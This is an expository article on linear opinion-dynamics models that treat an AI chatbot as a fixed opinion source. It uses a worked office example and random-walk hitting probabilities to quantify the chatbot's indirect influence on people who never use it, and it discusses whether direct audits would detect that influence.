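# Influence through intermediaries in linear opinion models, and whether audits of direct AI use can detect it

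## Opinion averaging on a network that includes an AI system

Linear opinion models describe how opinions change as people repeatedly adjust their views towards those of others. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they hear, with fixed weights that sum to one. Social psychologists, statisticians and sociologists developed the standard versions between the 1950s and the 1990s to study power in small groups and agreement among experts. More recent work applies them to networks that include an AI system.

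An AI system in such a network can influence people who never use it. Suppose an office is debating a four-day week, and one worker has never used a chatbot but eats lunch with colleagues who use one daily. The colleagues have asked the chatbot about the four-day week, its answers lean in favour, and some of that lean comes out in what they say at lunch. The worker gives their views some weight, so her own opinion shifts the same way. The chatbot's logs contain no record of her, and neither does a direct audit, which observes only the exchanges between an AI system and its users and how those users react. Linear opinion models make it possible to calculate how large this influence can be and to ask whether a direct audit could detect it. The underlying difficulty existed before chatbots. In *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks*, Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues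 (2020) list separating direct from indirect influence among the main obstacles to measuring social ties, a problem researchers have worked on since the 1950s.

### The DeGroot model

An opinion in these models is a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means fully against a proposal and 1 fully in favour. The social psychologist John French, who published the first model of this family in 1956, assumed "a unidimensional continuum of opinion" (quoted in Robert Dahl's essay *The Concept of Power*). This is a strong simplification, because some opinions do not fit on a single scale. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a favourite colour, which takes three numbers (red, green and blue), and a two-candidate election, where the opinion must be one name or the other. For an issue such as the four-day week, a single scale is a reasonable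 start.

The weight w_ij is the share of person i's next opinion that comes from person j in one step. A person can also place weight on their own current opinion, w_ii. Since the weights are shares, each person's weights add up to 1. Written as a table with one row per listener, they form a matrix W whose entries are never negative and whose rows each sum to 1, which mathematicians call a row-stochastic matrix. If x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions at step t, then the next list is

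x(t+1) = W x(t),

or, for one person, x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t). Everyone updates at the same moment and the weights never change.

French's example has three people in a row. The two at the ends hear only the person in the middle, who hears both of them. At each step, each person takes the plain average of their own opinion and those they hear. If the middle person starts at 1 and the others at 0, then after one step each end person is at 1/2, the average of 0 and 1, and the middle person is at 1/3, the average of 0, 1 and 0. As the step repeats, all three opinions converge to 3/7, or about 0.43. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, work out the general rule for this group, which is that the final common opinion is 2/7 of the first person's starting opinion plus 3/7 of the middle person's and 2/7 of the third's. French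 wanted these fractions as a measure of social power. In his model, a person's power is the weight of their starting opinion in the group's final one.

The statistician Morris DeGroot arrived at the general form in 1974 while working on a different problem. He wanted a simple procedure for a panel of experts, each with their own probabilities for the outcomes of an experiment, to agree on a common set. DeGroot dropped French's requirement that people weigh all the opinions they hear equally and allowed any row-stochastic W. The model is usually called the DeGroot model, and sometimes the French-DeGroot model.

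Whether the group reaches agreement depends on who listens to whom. Call a set of people closed if they place no weight on anyone outside it and each of them hears every other, directly or through a chain. Proskurnikov and Tempo state that the model reaches consensus from every possible starting point if and only if the network has a single closed set and opinions do not cycle inside it. For example, two people who each fully adopt the other's opinion will swap 0 and 1 forever, but they will converge if either keeps even a little weight on their own current view. Whether consensus occurs depends only on which weights are zero, while the sizes of the non-zero weights determine where the consensus lies and how long it takes to reach.

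### Fixed sources

A fixed source is an agent whose opinion never changes. Most researchers call it a stubborn agent or zealot. Its row in the matrix has w_ii = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the source is a closed set with one member.

When everyone hears a single fixed source, directly or through others, the consensus condition implies that everyone ends up with the source's opinion. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proved this under weaker assumptions than earlier papers had needed. Someone who places 0.99 on their own current opinion and only 0.01 on the source closes one per cent of the remaining gap at each step, so half the gap is gone after 69 steps and the rest eventually disappears. In this model, one chatbot with one user would eventually convert an entire connected office, though this should not be read as a forecast.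 Because any positive weight on the source leads to the same final opinion, the size of an AI system's influence becomes an interesting quantity only once something else in the model pulls opinions away from the source's.

A second fixed source with a different opinion prevents consensus, because neither source moves. The people between them settle at intermediate values. In Proskurnikov and Tempo's smallest case, one person places a third of their weight on each of two sources and a third on themselves. If the sources are at 1 and 0 and the person starts at 0, the person's opinion moves to 0.33, then 0.44, then 0.48, and approaches 0.5. Starting at 1 also leads to 0.5, because each step cuts the distance from 0.5 by two thirds. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves that, in general, everyone's final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions and does not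 depend on the others' starting opinions.

Opinions settle because of the assumption that people average over all their contacts at every step. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010), people meet at random instead, and stubborn agents who disagree with one another keep everyone else's opinions fluctuating indefinitely.

### People who keep part of their first opinion

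Real groups often disagree even without zealots. The psychologist Robert Abelson, who studied a continuous-time relative of French's model, found that it led to universal agreement so often that he asked "what on earth one must assume" to get the split communities that field studies reported. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen gave what is now the standard answer in *Social influence and opinions* (1990). In their model, the circumstances that formed a person's first opinion enter the average again at every step, alongside what other people say.

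In the form now in general use, person i starts with an innate opinion x_i(0) and has a stubbornness λ_i between 0 and 1, the weight they keep on that innate opinion:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

With λ_i = 0 this is DeGroot's rule. With λ_i = 1 the person never moves, so a fixed source is the extreme case of a stubborn person. When λ_i is between 0 and 1, a lone fixed source no longer pulls everyone all the way to its own opinion. For example, someone with innate opinion 0 and λ_i = 0.2 who listens only to a source at 1 settles at 0.8.

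The weight λ_i applies to a person's initial opinion, whereas the self-weight w_ii applies to their current one. A high w_ii only slows a person's change of opinion, while a positive λ_i limits it permanently. Proskurnikov and Tempo illustrate the effect of λ_i with a four-person weight matrix from Friedkin and Johnsen's work and opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. One member's opinion is fixed at 0.6, and the others start at −1, −0.2 and 1. If those three put no weight on their initial opinions, they all finish at 0.6. If they keep between a fifth and three tenths of their weight on those opinions, they finish at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

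If everyone either has some stubbornness or hears, through some chain, a person who does, opinions settle at a single outcome. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) and solving gives

x(∞) = V x(0), with V = (I − (I − Λ)W)⁻¹ Λ,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λ_i and I the identity matrix. Friedkin and Johnsen had already spelled out in 1990, for the case in which everybody shares the same stubbornness, what the entries of V mean. The entry v_ij is the total effect of person j on person i's final opinion, direct and indirect together, and each row of V sums to 1. So W holds the one-step influences and V the eventual ones, and v_ij can be large where w_ij is zero. The office worker's situation is of this kind.

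Two conventions vary across the literature. Proskurnikov and Tempo, like the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), use λ for susceptibility, so their λ is one minus the λ above. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) notes that two update rules are named after Friedkin and Johnsen: the original, and a variant that leaves out a person's own current opinion. The two rules are the same when nobody gives any weight to their own current opinion.

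### The AI system as a fixed source

Modellers usually treat an AI system as a fixed source whose "opinion" is the average stance of its output on the issue, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Taylor had earlier extended Abelson's model with "communication sources", such as mass media, whose opinions are fixed. Noorazar and colleagues reserve the word media for a fully stubborn agent with a direct link to everybody. An AI system need not have such a link, and the interesting cases are those in which it reaches some people only through others. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, modelled an AI system that rewrites the posts people exchange. They did not build in a fixed source, but found that a simple linear form of rewriting is equivalent to adding an "invisible neighbor" with a persistent opinion to everyone's circle.

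The case for treating an AI system as a single source with a fixed opinion is that conversations do not change a deployed language model's parameters, and one model answers many people. Different models may also count as roughly one source on some issues. When Tsirtsis and colleagues prompted models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) for statements on contested topics such as abortion and feminism, the models expressed largely similar opinions. But a model's stance also depends on its instructions. In the same experiments, adding a more conservative viewpoint to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text, weakened and even reversed the models' tilt in favour of abortion when they edited posts. A chatbot that adapts to each user in this way is better represented by several sources, or by none.

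Retraining is the more serious problem. If developers train the next version on text that its users wrote, the system's opinion starts to follow theirs. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such a system to the DeGroot model. Its output a(t) follows

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t),

where m(t) is a weighted average of the population's current beliefs and ρ is the share of the old output that survives each update. A fixed source has ρ = 1. For any smaller ρ the system is no longer a closed set of its own, since it listens to the people who listen to it, and under mild conditions everyone including the system converges to one consensus. Acemoglu and colleagues also start the system off with no view of its own. Its influence then consists entirely in changing how much each person's initial belief counts, through whose beliefs dominate the training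 data.

When the system does start with a view, assuming that it is a fixed source can change where opinions end up. Suppose the system starts at 1, and its only user starts at 0 and gives equal weight to their own opinion and the system's at every step. If the system is fixed, the user's opinion converges to 1. If the system instead takes a tenth of its opinion from the user at every step, both converge to 5/6.

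There is some evidence that this loop operates outside the opinion models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that language models absorb their users' beliefs, reinforce them and absorb them again, reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after releases of new GPT versions. But a fixed source that influences everybody would also lower diversity, so the drops are better evidence that models influence people than that people influence models. In practice, whether the system can be treated as a fixed source depends on how fast it changes. With ρ = 0.99, it still carries 90 per cent of its original output after ten steps, so a fixed source is a fair approximation over that period but a poor one over hundreds of steps.

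### A five-node example

The smallest network with all the relevant features has two sources with fixed opinions and three people. The sources are the AI system A, with opinion 1, and a news source N, with opinion 0. The people are the office worker T, who is the target whose final opinion is in question, and her two colleagues, M1 and M2. Only M1 uses the AI system. All three people have λ = 0, so the two sources are the only anchors. Each row of the table gives one listener's weights.

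| Listener | A | N | M1 | M2 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (AI system, opinion 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N (news source, opinion 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| M2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

T places no weight on A or N. She hears only from the intermediaries, M1 and M2. The intermediaries also listen to each other, and M2 listens to T, so part of what T hears from M2 is her own earlier opinion.

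Suppose all three people start at 0. In the first step, only M1 moves, to 0.5. In the second, M2 moves to 0.2 and T moves to 0.25, towards a system she has never used. Because A and N disagree, the process cannot end in consensus. T's final opinion depends only on the weights, not on anyone's starting opinion. It equals the probability that a random walk from T, moving along the weights in the table, reaches A before N.

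## Hitting probability as the measure of total influence

The office worker's final opinion equals a probability because settled opinions and random-walk probabilities satisfy the same equations. This hitting probability, h, is the chance that a random walk starting from a person reaches the AI system before any other stopping point. It measures the AI system's total contribution to that person's final opinion, both directly and through others.

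### From averages to a random walk

When opinions have stopped changing, each person's opinion is the weighted average of the opinions they hear. With the AI system A at 1 and the news source N at 0, this means

x_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j for each person i, with x_A = 1 and x_N = 0.

Now set opinions aside and picture a token that moves around the network at random. From person i it moves to j with probability w_ij, so it always goes from a listener to someone they listen to, against the direction in which opinions travel. It stops at A or N, whichever it reaches first. Write h_i for the probability that a token starting at person i stops at A. After one move the token is at j with probability w_ij, and from there its chance of stopping at A is h_j. Adding up the possibilities gives

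h_i = Σ_j w_ij h_j for each person i, with h_A = 1 and h_N = 0.

These are the equations for x with h in place of x, so x and h are equal if the equations have only one solution. They do, because everyone in the office hears a source through some chain. Suppose there were two solutions, and take the person for whom they differ most. That person's gap between the two solutions is a weighted average of the gaps of the people and sources they hear. None of those gaps is larger, so they must all be equally large. The same holds for whoever those people hear, and so on along the chain to a source. The gap at a source is zero, because both solutions give A the value 1 and N the value 0, so the largest gap is zero and the two solutions are the same.

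If the sources hold other opinions, say a for the AI system and b for the news source, person i settles at h_i a + (1 − h_i) b. So h_i is the AI system's weight in that person's final opinion. If the system's opinion shifts by some amount and all the weights stay the same, the person's final opinion shifts by h_i times that amount.

The token is only a device for calculation. In *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, Boudourides (2026) treats fixed sources as the boundary of the network and presents the link to random walks as an analogy, without claiming that opinions themselves move at random.

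### The office example solved

For the three people in the office, the equations are

h_M1 = 0.5 + 0.3 h_M2
h_M2 = 0.4 h_M1 + 0.2 h_T
h_T = 0.5 h_M1 + 0.5 h_M2.

The 0.5 in the top line is M1's direct weight on the AI system. The weights on N drop out because h_N = 0. Substituting the expression for h_T into the middle line gives 0.9 h_M2 = 0.5 h_M1, so h_M2 is five ninths of h_M1. The top line then gives h_M1 = 0.6, so h_M2 = 1/3 and h_T = 7/15, or about 0.467.

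So the AI system supplies almost half of T's final opinion, although she places no direct weight on the system. M2 also places no direct weight on it, but M2 reads the news and ends up with less of the AI system's view than T does. M1's total of 0.6 is higher than M1's direct weight of 0.5 because some of what M1 hears from M2 came from the AI system. If the developer lowered the system's stance from 1 to 0.8, T's final opinion would be about 0.09 lower.

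For larger networks it is easier to use matrices. Let Q hold the weights that people place on one another and r the weights they place directly on A. Then h = Qh + r, and solving for h gives

h = (I − Q)⁻¹ r.

In the office, the rows of Q for M1, M2 and T are (0, 0.3, 0), (0.4, 0, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and r is (0.5, 0, 0). The inverse can also be written as a sum:

(I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + ...

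Each term covers walks of one length. An entry of Qᵏ is the probability of going from one person to another in exactly k moves without having stopped on the way, so Qᵏr gives the probability of making k moves among people and then stepping to A. T's shortest route to A goes through M1 and has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The only three-move route, T to M2 to M1 to A, adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The two four-move routes add 0.03 (T to M1 to M2 to M1 to A) and 0.025 (T to M2 to T to M1 to A). The running total is 0.25, 0.35 and 0.405 after two, three and four moves, and it approaches 7/15. If all three people start at 0, these totals are also T's opinions after the same numbers of steps.

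Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013), in *Opinion maximization in social networks*, call the inverse by its standard name, the fundamental matrix. Its entries are the expected number of visits a walk makes to each person before it stops. A walk from T visits M1 0.93 times on average. M1 is the only person who uses the AI system, and half of all visits to M1 lead directly to it, so T's hitting probability is half of 0.93.

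### Innate opinions as stopping points

People who keep some weight on their innate opinion, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, fit into the same picture. Whenever the walk is at person i, it stops there with probability λ_i and takes i's innate opinion as its result. Otherwise it moves on along the weights. The equation for each person becomes

h_i = (1 − λ_i) Σ_j w_ij h_j,

and in matrix form h = (I − (I − Λ)Q)⁻¹ (I − Λ) r, where Λ again holds the stubbornness values. The matrix V from the Friedkin-Johnsen solution is then a table of stopping probabilities, in which v_ij is the chance that a walk from i ends at the innate opinion of j. Each row of V sums to 1 because every walk stops sooner or later, which holds, as *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states, in any group with some stubbornness where everyone hears everyone else through some chain.

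Suppose all three people in the office have λ = 0.2.

| Person | Direct weight on A | h with λ = 0 | h with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| M2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| T | 0 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The AI system's influence falls by about a quarter on M1 and by almost half on M2 and T. A walk has a 20 per cent chance of stopping at each person it visits, so influence falls more along longer routes. T's final opinion now consists of 25 per cent AI system, 29 per cent news source, 22 per cent her own innate opinion, and about 12 per cent each from the innate opinions of M1 and M2. Boudourides proves more generally that lowering anyone's stubbornness never reduces a fixed source's influence on anybody.

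Javad Ghaderi and R. Srikant stated the result in its general form in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*. They give each partly stubborn person an extra node that holds that person's innate opinion and ends any walk that reaches it. A walk also ends when it reaches a fully stubborn agent. Their lemma states that each stubborn agent's share in a person's final opinion is the probability that a walk from that person reaches the agent's stopping point before any other.

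Ghaderi and Srikant also show that the final opinions match the voltages in an electrical circuit, with ties as resistors and stubborn agents as voltage sources. If four agents stand in a line and the two at the ends are fixed at 0 and 1, the voltage changes in equal steps, so the two in the middle settle at 1/3 and 2/3. The circuit helps build intuition, but it assumes that influence runs both ways along a tie, as current does through a resistor. Unlike the random walk, which also allows one-way influence, it cannot represent the office, where T listens to M1 but M1 does not listen to T.

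The hitting probability requires weights that are never negative, because a negative weight cannot be a probability. Shrinate and Tripathy (2024), in *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model*, study networks in which some people move away from the opinions of those they dislike. They trace influence instead with the signal flow graph, which engineers use for systems of linear equations. If some colleagues reacted against anything that sounded like a chatbot, the hitting probability as defined here would not apply to them.

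### People who meet at random

Colleagues update their opinions at different times. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, by Acemoglu, Como and two co-authors, models this with random meetings in which one person's opinion moves part of the way towards the other's. Opinions keep fluctuating, but hitting probabilities still give their long-run averages. Each person's expected opinion is the average of the stubborn agents' opinions, weighted by the probability that a walk from that person reaches each agent first. In a simulation of the four-agent line, the opinions of the two people in the middle kept swinging between 0 and 1, while their averages over time quickly approached 1/3 and 2/3.

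The voter model, a special case that mathematicians introduced in the 1970s, shows why the walk runs from listener to source. In this model, a person adopts the whole opinion of whoever they meet. Someone's present opinion can therefore be traced back to the last person they copied, then to the last person whom that person had copied by then, and so on. This trail is a random walk that ends at a stubborn agent. Here the hitting probability is the chance that the opinion a person holds today originated with the AI system.

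A person's opinion can vary widely around its long-run average. Acemoglu, Como and their co-authors analyse one person between two sources at 0 and 1, who moves halfway towards whichever source they meet. In the long run, that person's opinion at a given moment is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the person moves a smaller distance at each meeting, the average stays at 1/2 but the opinion varies less. A single survey of T could therefore give an answer far from 0.467 even if the model and its weights were exactly right.

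### Choosing whom to influence

Researchers have mostly used these walks to plan campaigns. Gionis and colleagues asked which k people a campaign should win over, fixing their expressed opinions at 1, to raise the average opinion in a network the most. In their construction, each person has a copy node that holds their innate opinion and ends any walk that reaches it. Each person the campaign wins over also ends the walk, with the value 1. Finding the best k people is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Choosing them one at a time, always taking the person who raises the average most, is guaranteed to achieve at least about 63 per cent of the best possible result.

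The guarantee depends on diminishing returns. Some of the walks that a new stopping point captures would otherwise have ended at an existing one, so the more stopping points there are, the less a new one adds. Similarly, when an AI system gains a user in an office where many people already use it, its total influence rises, but by less than if that person were the only user.

Yildiz and co-authors studied where to place stubborn agents in the voter model. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, considered a case closer to an AI system. They added a new fixed source to a network and limited the number of people it could reach directly. On Twitter networks with tens of thousands of users, they found that a source with a few well-chosen contacts could noticeably shift opinions across the whole population, though they calculated this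 shift from the model rather than observing it.

Influence over a group is the average of h over its members. In the office this average is again 0.467, because T's opinion is the plain average of her colleagues'. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) uses this kind of average, with each person's innate opinion contributing to public opinion in proportion to its influence. In one special case, nobody has an advantage. Tsirtsis and colleagues show that the group's average final opinion equals its average innate opinion if everyone is equally stubborn and the weights each person receives from others sum to 1, as the weights they give do. Gionis and colleagues found the same for undirected networks and called the result surprising. A fixed source with even one listener breaks this balance, because it receives weight from others and gives them none.

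A source's direct weights can be a poor guide to its total influence. Boudourides compared the two on eight networks, fixing each member's opinion at 1 in turn while everyone else started at 0. In a Twitter network of 475 accounts from the US Congress, the account with the largest sum of direct weights ranked only 80th in total modelled influence. In other networks the rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.989 for a set of emails within a European research institution. Boudourides drew the stubbornness values at random and had no data on opinions, so the comparison shows only what the model implies for these networks.

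### One fixed source, or none

An AI system's influence depends on what else anchors opinions. Suppose the news source shuts down, and M1 and M2 move the weight they gave it onto their own current opinions. A is now the only stopping point, and everyone has a path to it, so every walk eventually reaches it. This makes h equal to 1 for all three people and raises T's final opinion from 0.467 to 1, although neither the AI system nor the way M1 uses it has changed.

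Earlier proofs of this consensus assumed that every ordinary agent places some weight on the stubborn one. Abrahamsson and colleagues show that only one ordinary agent needs to do so if the ordinary agents all hear one another through some chain. The proof uses the sum over walks. At each step some probability passes from the ordinary agents to the source, so Qⁿ shrinks to zero and the sum converges to (I − Q)⁻¹. Every row of the full weight matrix sums to 1, so r equals (I − Q) times a column of ones, and (I − Q)⁻¹ r is therefore a column of ones.

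The result also holds under some more realistic assumptions. *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2020) studies a model in which people see only one another's yes-or-no actions, and each person chooses yes with probability equal to their opinion. Everyone still converges on the stubborn agent's view, even if that agent's behaviour drifts for a while before settling, as an AI system's stance might over several versions.

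An AI system retrained on its users' text is no longer a fixed source. If N remains, it is the only fixed source, and everyone's opinion, including the AI system's, eventually settles at 0. But T comes within 0.01 of her resting opinion after seven steps, so if retraining is slow, people's opinions stay close to those that h predicts for the system's current stance and shift as that stance changes.

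When there is no fixed source and no agent has an innate opinion, the right measure of total influence is the share of time that an endless walk spends at each agent, called the stationary distribution. Hitting probability doesn't work here because a walk on a connected network never stops, so it eventually reaches the AI system from every starting point, and h is 1 however much the system matters. An agent's share is the weight of its starting opinion in the final consensus. Ghaderi and Srikant show that when people weigh all their contacts equally and ties run both ways, the share is proportional to the number of contacts. French's fractions of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 are a stationary distribution, with each person counted among their own contacts. The 5/6 that a retrained system and its only user converged to earlier is also a stationary share, because an endless walk between the two spends five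 sixths of its time at the system.

In some networks, only some people have a path to a source or stubborn person. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* calls the others oblivious. Two colleagues who listen only to each other are an example. A walk that reaches them never leaves, so I − Q has no inverse. The AI system's influence on them is zero. If they come to agree with each other, their shared view acts as one more fixed source for anyone who listens to them, and the calculation works again once it treats them as a stopping point for walks.

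### Speed, intent and harm

A hitting probability does not measure how quickly influence takes effect. Suppose everyone in the office becomes slower to change, keeping 90 per cent of their weight on their own current opinion and splitting the rest in the old proportions. All the values of h stay the same, because a token that waits longer at one person still moves to each of the others with the same probabilities once it leaves. But T now needs about 90 steps to come within 0.01 of her resting opinion. Hunter and Zaman prove a stronger result for a model in which people become more stubborn over time, each at their own rate. Average opinions still converge to values that depend only on the network and the stubborn agents, provided people do not stop listening too quickly. Boudourides reports timing separately from final influence, with one number for when a source's influence first arrives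 and another for when opinions stabilise. The arrival time is the length of the shortest chain, which is two steps for T.

The hitting probability h also does not measure how far anyone's opinion has moved. If the news source also favoured the four-day week, T's hitting probability would still be 7/15, but her final opinion would be the same if the AI system took the news source's view or had no view. In addition, h gives the effect of changing the system's stance, not of removing the system. If the system were removed, M1 would have to redistribute half of their attention, and the outcome would depend on where it went.

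All of this assumes the weights are known. Boudourides warns that scores computed from email or retweet networks do not identify causal influence, because contact is only a proxy for influence, and estimating the weights from people's opinions is a separate problem.

The AI system's share of T's final opinion, 7/15, would be the same whether the developer had trained the system to favour a four-day week, the lean was an accident of the training data, or it reflected good evidence. The news source has a larger share, 8/15, but that share alone does not show that its influence is harmful. Whether the AI system's influence is harmful depends on whether what it says about the four-day week is accurate, and on whether T would object if she knew where her colleagues' views came from.

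## Influence on people who have no direct link to the AI system

The AI system's influence on T is routed influence because she places no weight on the system (w_TA = 0) but her hitting probability h_T is above zero. M1 also has a positive h, but M1 uses the system, so the influence on M1 is at least partly direct. A colleague who listened only to the news source would have w = 0 and h = 0, so the system would not influence them.

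Whether h is above zero depends only on which links exist. Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues (2013) state in *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* that a fixed source has a share in someone's final opinion exactly when some path connects the two without passing through another fixed source. An intermediary who never changes their mind therefore blocks the path. If M1 consulted the chatbot every day but held a fixed opinion on the four-day week, T's hitting probability would be zero.

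The intermediary can be a person, a web page that somebody wrote with the chatbot's help, or a second AI system that draws on the first. An AI system that rewrites the messages T receives is a different case, because it has its own weight in her average even if she never opens it.

### Direct and routed shares

The equation for h already separates the two kinds of influence:

h_i = w_iA + Σ_{j≠A} w_ij h_j.

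The first term is the AI system's direct weight, and the sum is its influence through other people. For T, the direct weight is zero and the sum is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 7/15, so all of the influence is indirect. For M1, the direct weight is 0.5 and M2 contributes 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. If a person keeps some weight on their own current opinion, the sum includes a term w_ii h_i, and dividing the other terms by 1 − w_ii removes it.

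The 0.1 that M1 receives from M2 originates in M1's own use of the system, because M2 is connected to the system only through M1. If M1 stopped using the system, M1's entire 0.6 would disappear. All of the influence on T, however, originates in someone else's use.

The values of h for the three people sum to 1.4, and M2 and T account for 0.8 of that. So 57 per cent of the system's influence in this office falls on people who never use it.

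### The most that intermediaries can pass on

Suppose every path from T to A crosses some set C of intermediaries. M1 and M2 together form such a set, and so does M1 alone, as the only user. Let e_c be the probability that a walk from T first enters the set at member c. Then

h_T = Σ_{c in C} e_c h_c.

This holds because every walk from T that reaches A must enter C, and these walks can be grouped by the first member of C they meet. A walk's next moves depend only on its current position, so a walk at c reaches A with probability h_c.

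If the set contains both colleagues, a walk from T enters it at each one with probability 0.5, which gives 7/15 as before. If the set contains only M1, a walk from T reaches M1 before N with probability 7/9, and 7/9 × 0.6 is again 7/15.

Probabilists call this a first-passage decomposition. In *Influence and Connectivity in Networks*, Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2025) prove a version for counts of walks that give longer walks less weight. They note that the same sets of walks describe transition probabilities when each row of the network's matrix sums to 1. Vassio and colleagues use the case of a single intermediary in networks without loops, where influence multiplies along the path.

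The entry probabilities sum to at most 1, so h_T cannot be larger than the largest h_c. A change in the AI system's stance therefore never moves T further than it moves the most influenced intermediary. If the system's stance drops by 0.2, M1's final opinion drops by 0.12 and T's by about 0.09. This limit holds however many intermediaries T has. If she had ten colleagues, each with an h of 0.6, her own h would be their average, 0.6.

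The limit is the intermediary's total h, which can be far above the weight they give the AI system directly. Suppose two users each give 0.1 to the AI system, 0.02 to the news and 0.88 to each other. Because they reinforce each other, both reach an h of 0.83, and so does anyone who listens only to them, although nobody gives the system a direct weight above 0.1. The limit also applies to each person separately, so it doesn't cap the total across a group. If a hundred people listened only to M1, each would have an h of 0.6, and their combined h would be a hundred times M1's.

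### Loss along a chain

The AI system's influence weakens on the way to T when people along the path also give weight to other anchors. For example, suppose that in a one-way chain the first person gives 0.9 of their weight to the AI system and 0.1 to the news source, and everyone after that gives 0.9 to the person before them and 0.1 to the news source. Each link multiplies h by 0.9, so h is 0.59 after five links, falls below a half at the seventh, and is 0.35 after ten.

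The table compares this chain with two variants. In the first, everybody also has a stubbornness of 0.1. In the second, nobody is stubborn, the chain is very long, and conversation runs both ways, with each person splitting the 0.9 equally between their two neighbours.

| Links from the AI system | One-way | One-way, λ = 0.1 | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
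| 10 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The two-way chain loses far more influence because a walk can move back and forth along it, and each extra step is another chance to end at the news source. In most friendships influence runs both ways, so 0.9 per link is probably too high for ordinary conversation. That figure may be a better fit for a chain of web pages that copy from one another.

Distance alone does not reduce the AI system's influence, since h is 1 at every distance when the AI system is the only anchor. How influence falls along a line also depends on where the competing source is. Ghaderi and Srikant's *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* considers a line between two fixed sources, where influence falls in equal steps. In a line of eleven agents, the AI system's share is therefore still 0.5 after five links.

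Imprecise retelling does not weaken influence on average if the errors cancel out. In Hunter and Zaman's model, people post noisy versions of their opinions, and the noise leaves average final opinions unchanged as long as it averages to zero. This result would not cover a colleague who softened whatever the chatbot had said, because softening consistently shifts opinions towards the middle.

T's own observations also affect how much influence reaches her. In *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media*, Chen, Farokhi and colleagues (2025) simulated fifty agents who judged a news outlet's bias both from its articles and from one another. One agent, with ties to about half of the others, never changed its view. When the articles gave a clear signal, the rest still judged the bias with reasonable accuracy. When the signal was noisy, the stubborn agent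 had more influence and some of the others misjudged the bias. Their model is more elaborate than a weighted average with fixed sources, but the result is consistent with the chain, where good independent evidence at every link competes with the influence being passed along.

### Delay

Routed influence also arrives late. The table follows the office from a start at 0.

| Step | M1 | M2 | T |
|---|---|---|---|
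| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.560 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.294 | 0.405 |
| Final | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.467 |

After one step, M1 has moved 83 per cent of the way to their final opinion and T has not moved. After three steps, T has moved 75 per cent of the way to hers. Anyone who measured opinions in the office after the first step would conclude that the system influences only its user.

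The delay is easier to see in the one-way chain, where the tenth person stays at 0 for nine steps and then jumps to 0.35. Real people change more slowly. If everyone keeps 90 per cent of their weight on their current opinion, a walk takes ten steps on average to cross each link, so the fifth person's opinion moves gradually, around step 50 instead of at step 5.

For larger networks, Ghaderi and Srikant derive upper limits on how long opinions take to settle. When the stubborn agents are fully stubborn, the limit grows with the distance to the nearest of them and with the number of shortest paths that pass through a single link. With one fully stubborn agent, the limit is proportional to the size of the group if everyone talks to everyone else, and grows with the square of the size if people form a ring and talk only to their two neighbours. They also note that adding fully stubborn agents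 speeds up convergence. A second news source would thus reduce the AI system's influence on T and bring her to her final opinion sooner.

### Finding the intermediary that matters most

The standard way to find the key intermediary is to remove each candidate in turn and recompute h_T. But there are at least two ways to remove someone, and in the office they lead to opposite conclusions about M2.

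One way to measure how much of the AI system's influence on T passes through a person is to block that person, so that any walk that reaches them ends there and counts as zero. The resulting drop in h_T is the influence that passes through them. By the first-entrance identity, this drop equals the probability that a walk from T reaches the person, multiplied by the person's own h, so h_T doesn't have to be recomputed. An important intermediary needs both factors, so someone with heavy exposure to the AI system contributes nothing if T never hears them, even through other people.

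The other is to have the person leave the office. Everyone who listened to that person then divides the weight they gave that person among their remaining contacts, in the same proportions as before.

| Colleague | Chance that a walk from T reaches them | Own h | Influence on T passing through them | h_T if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0 |
| M2 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

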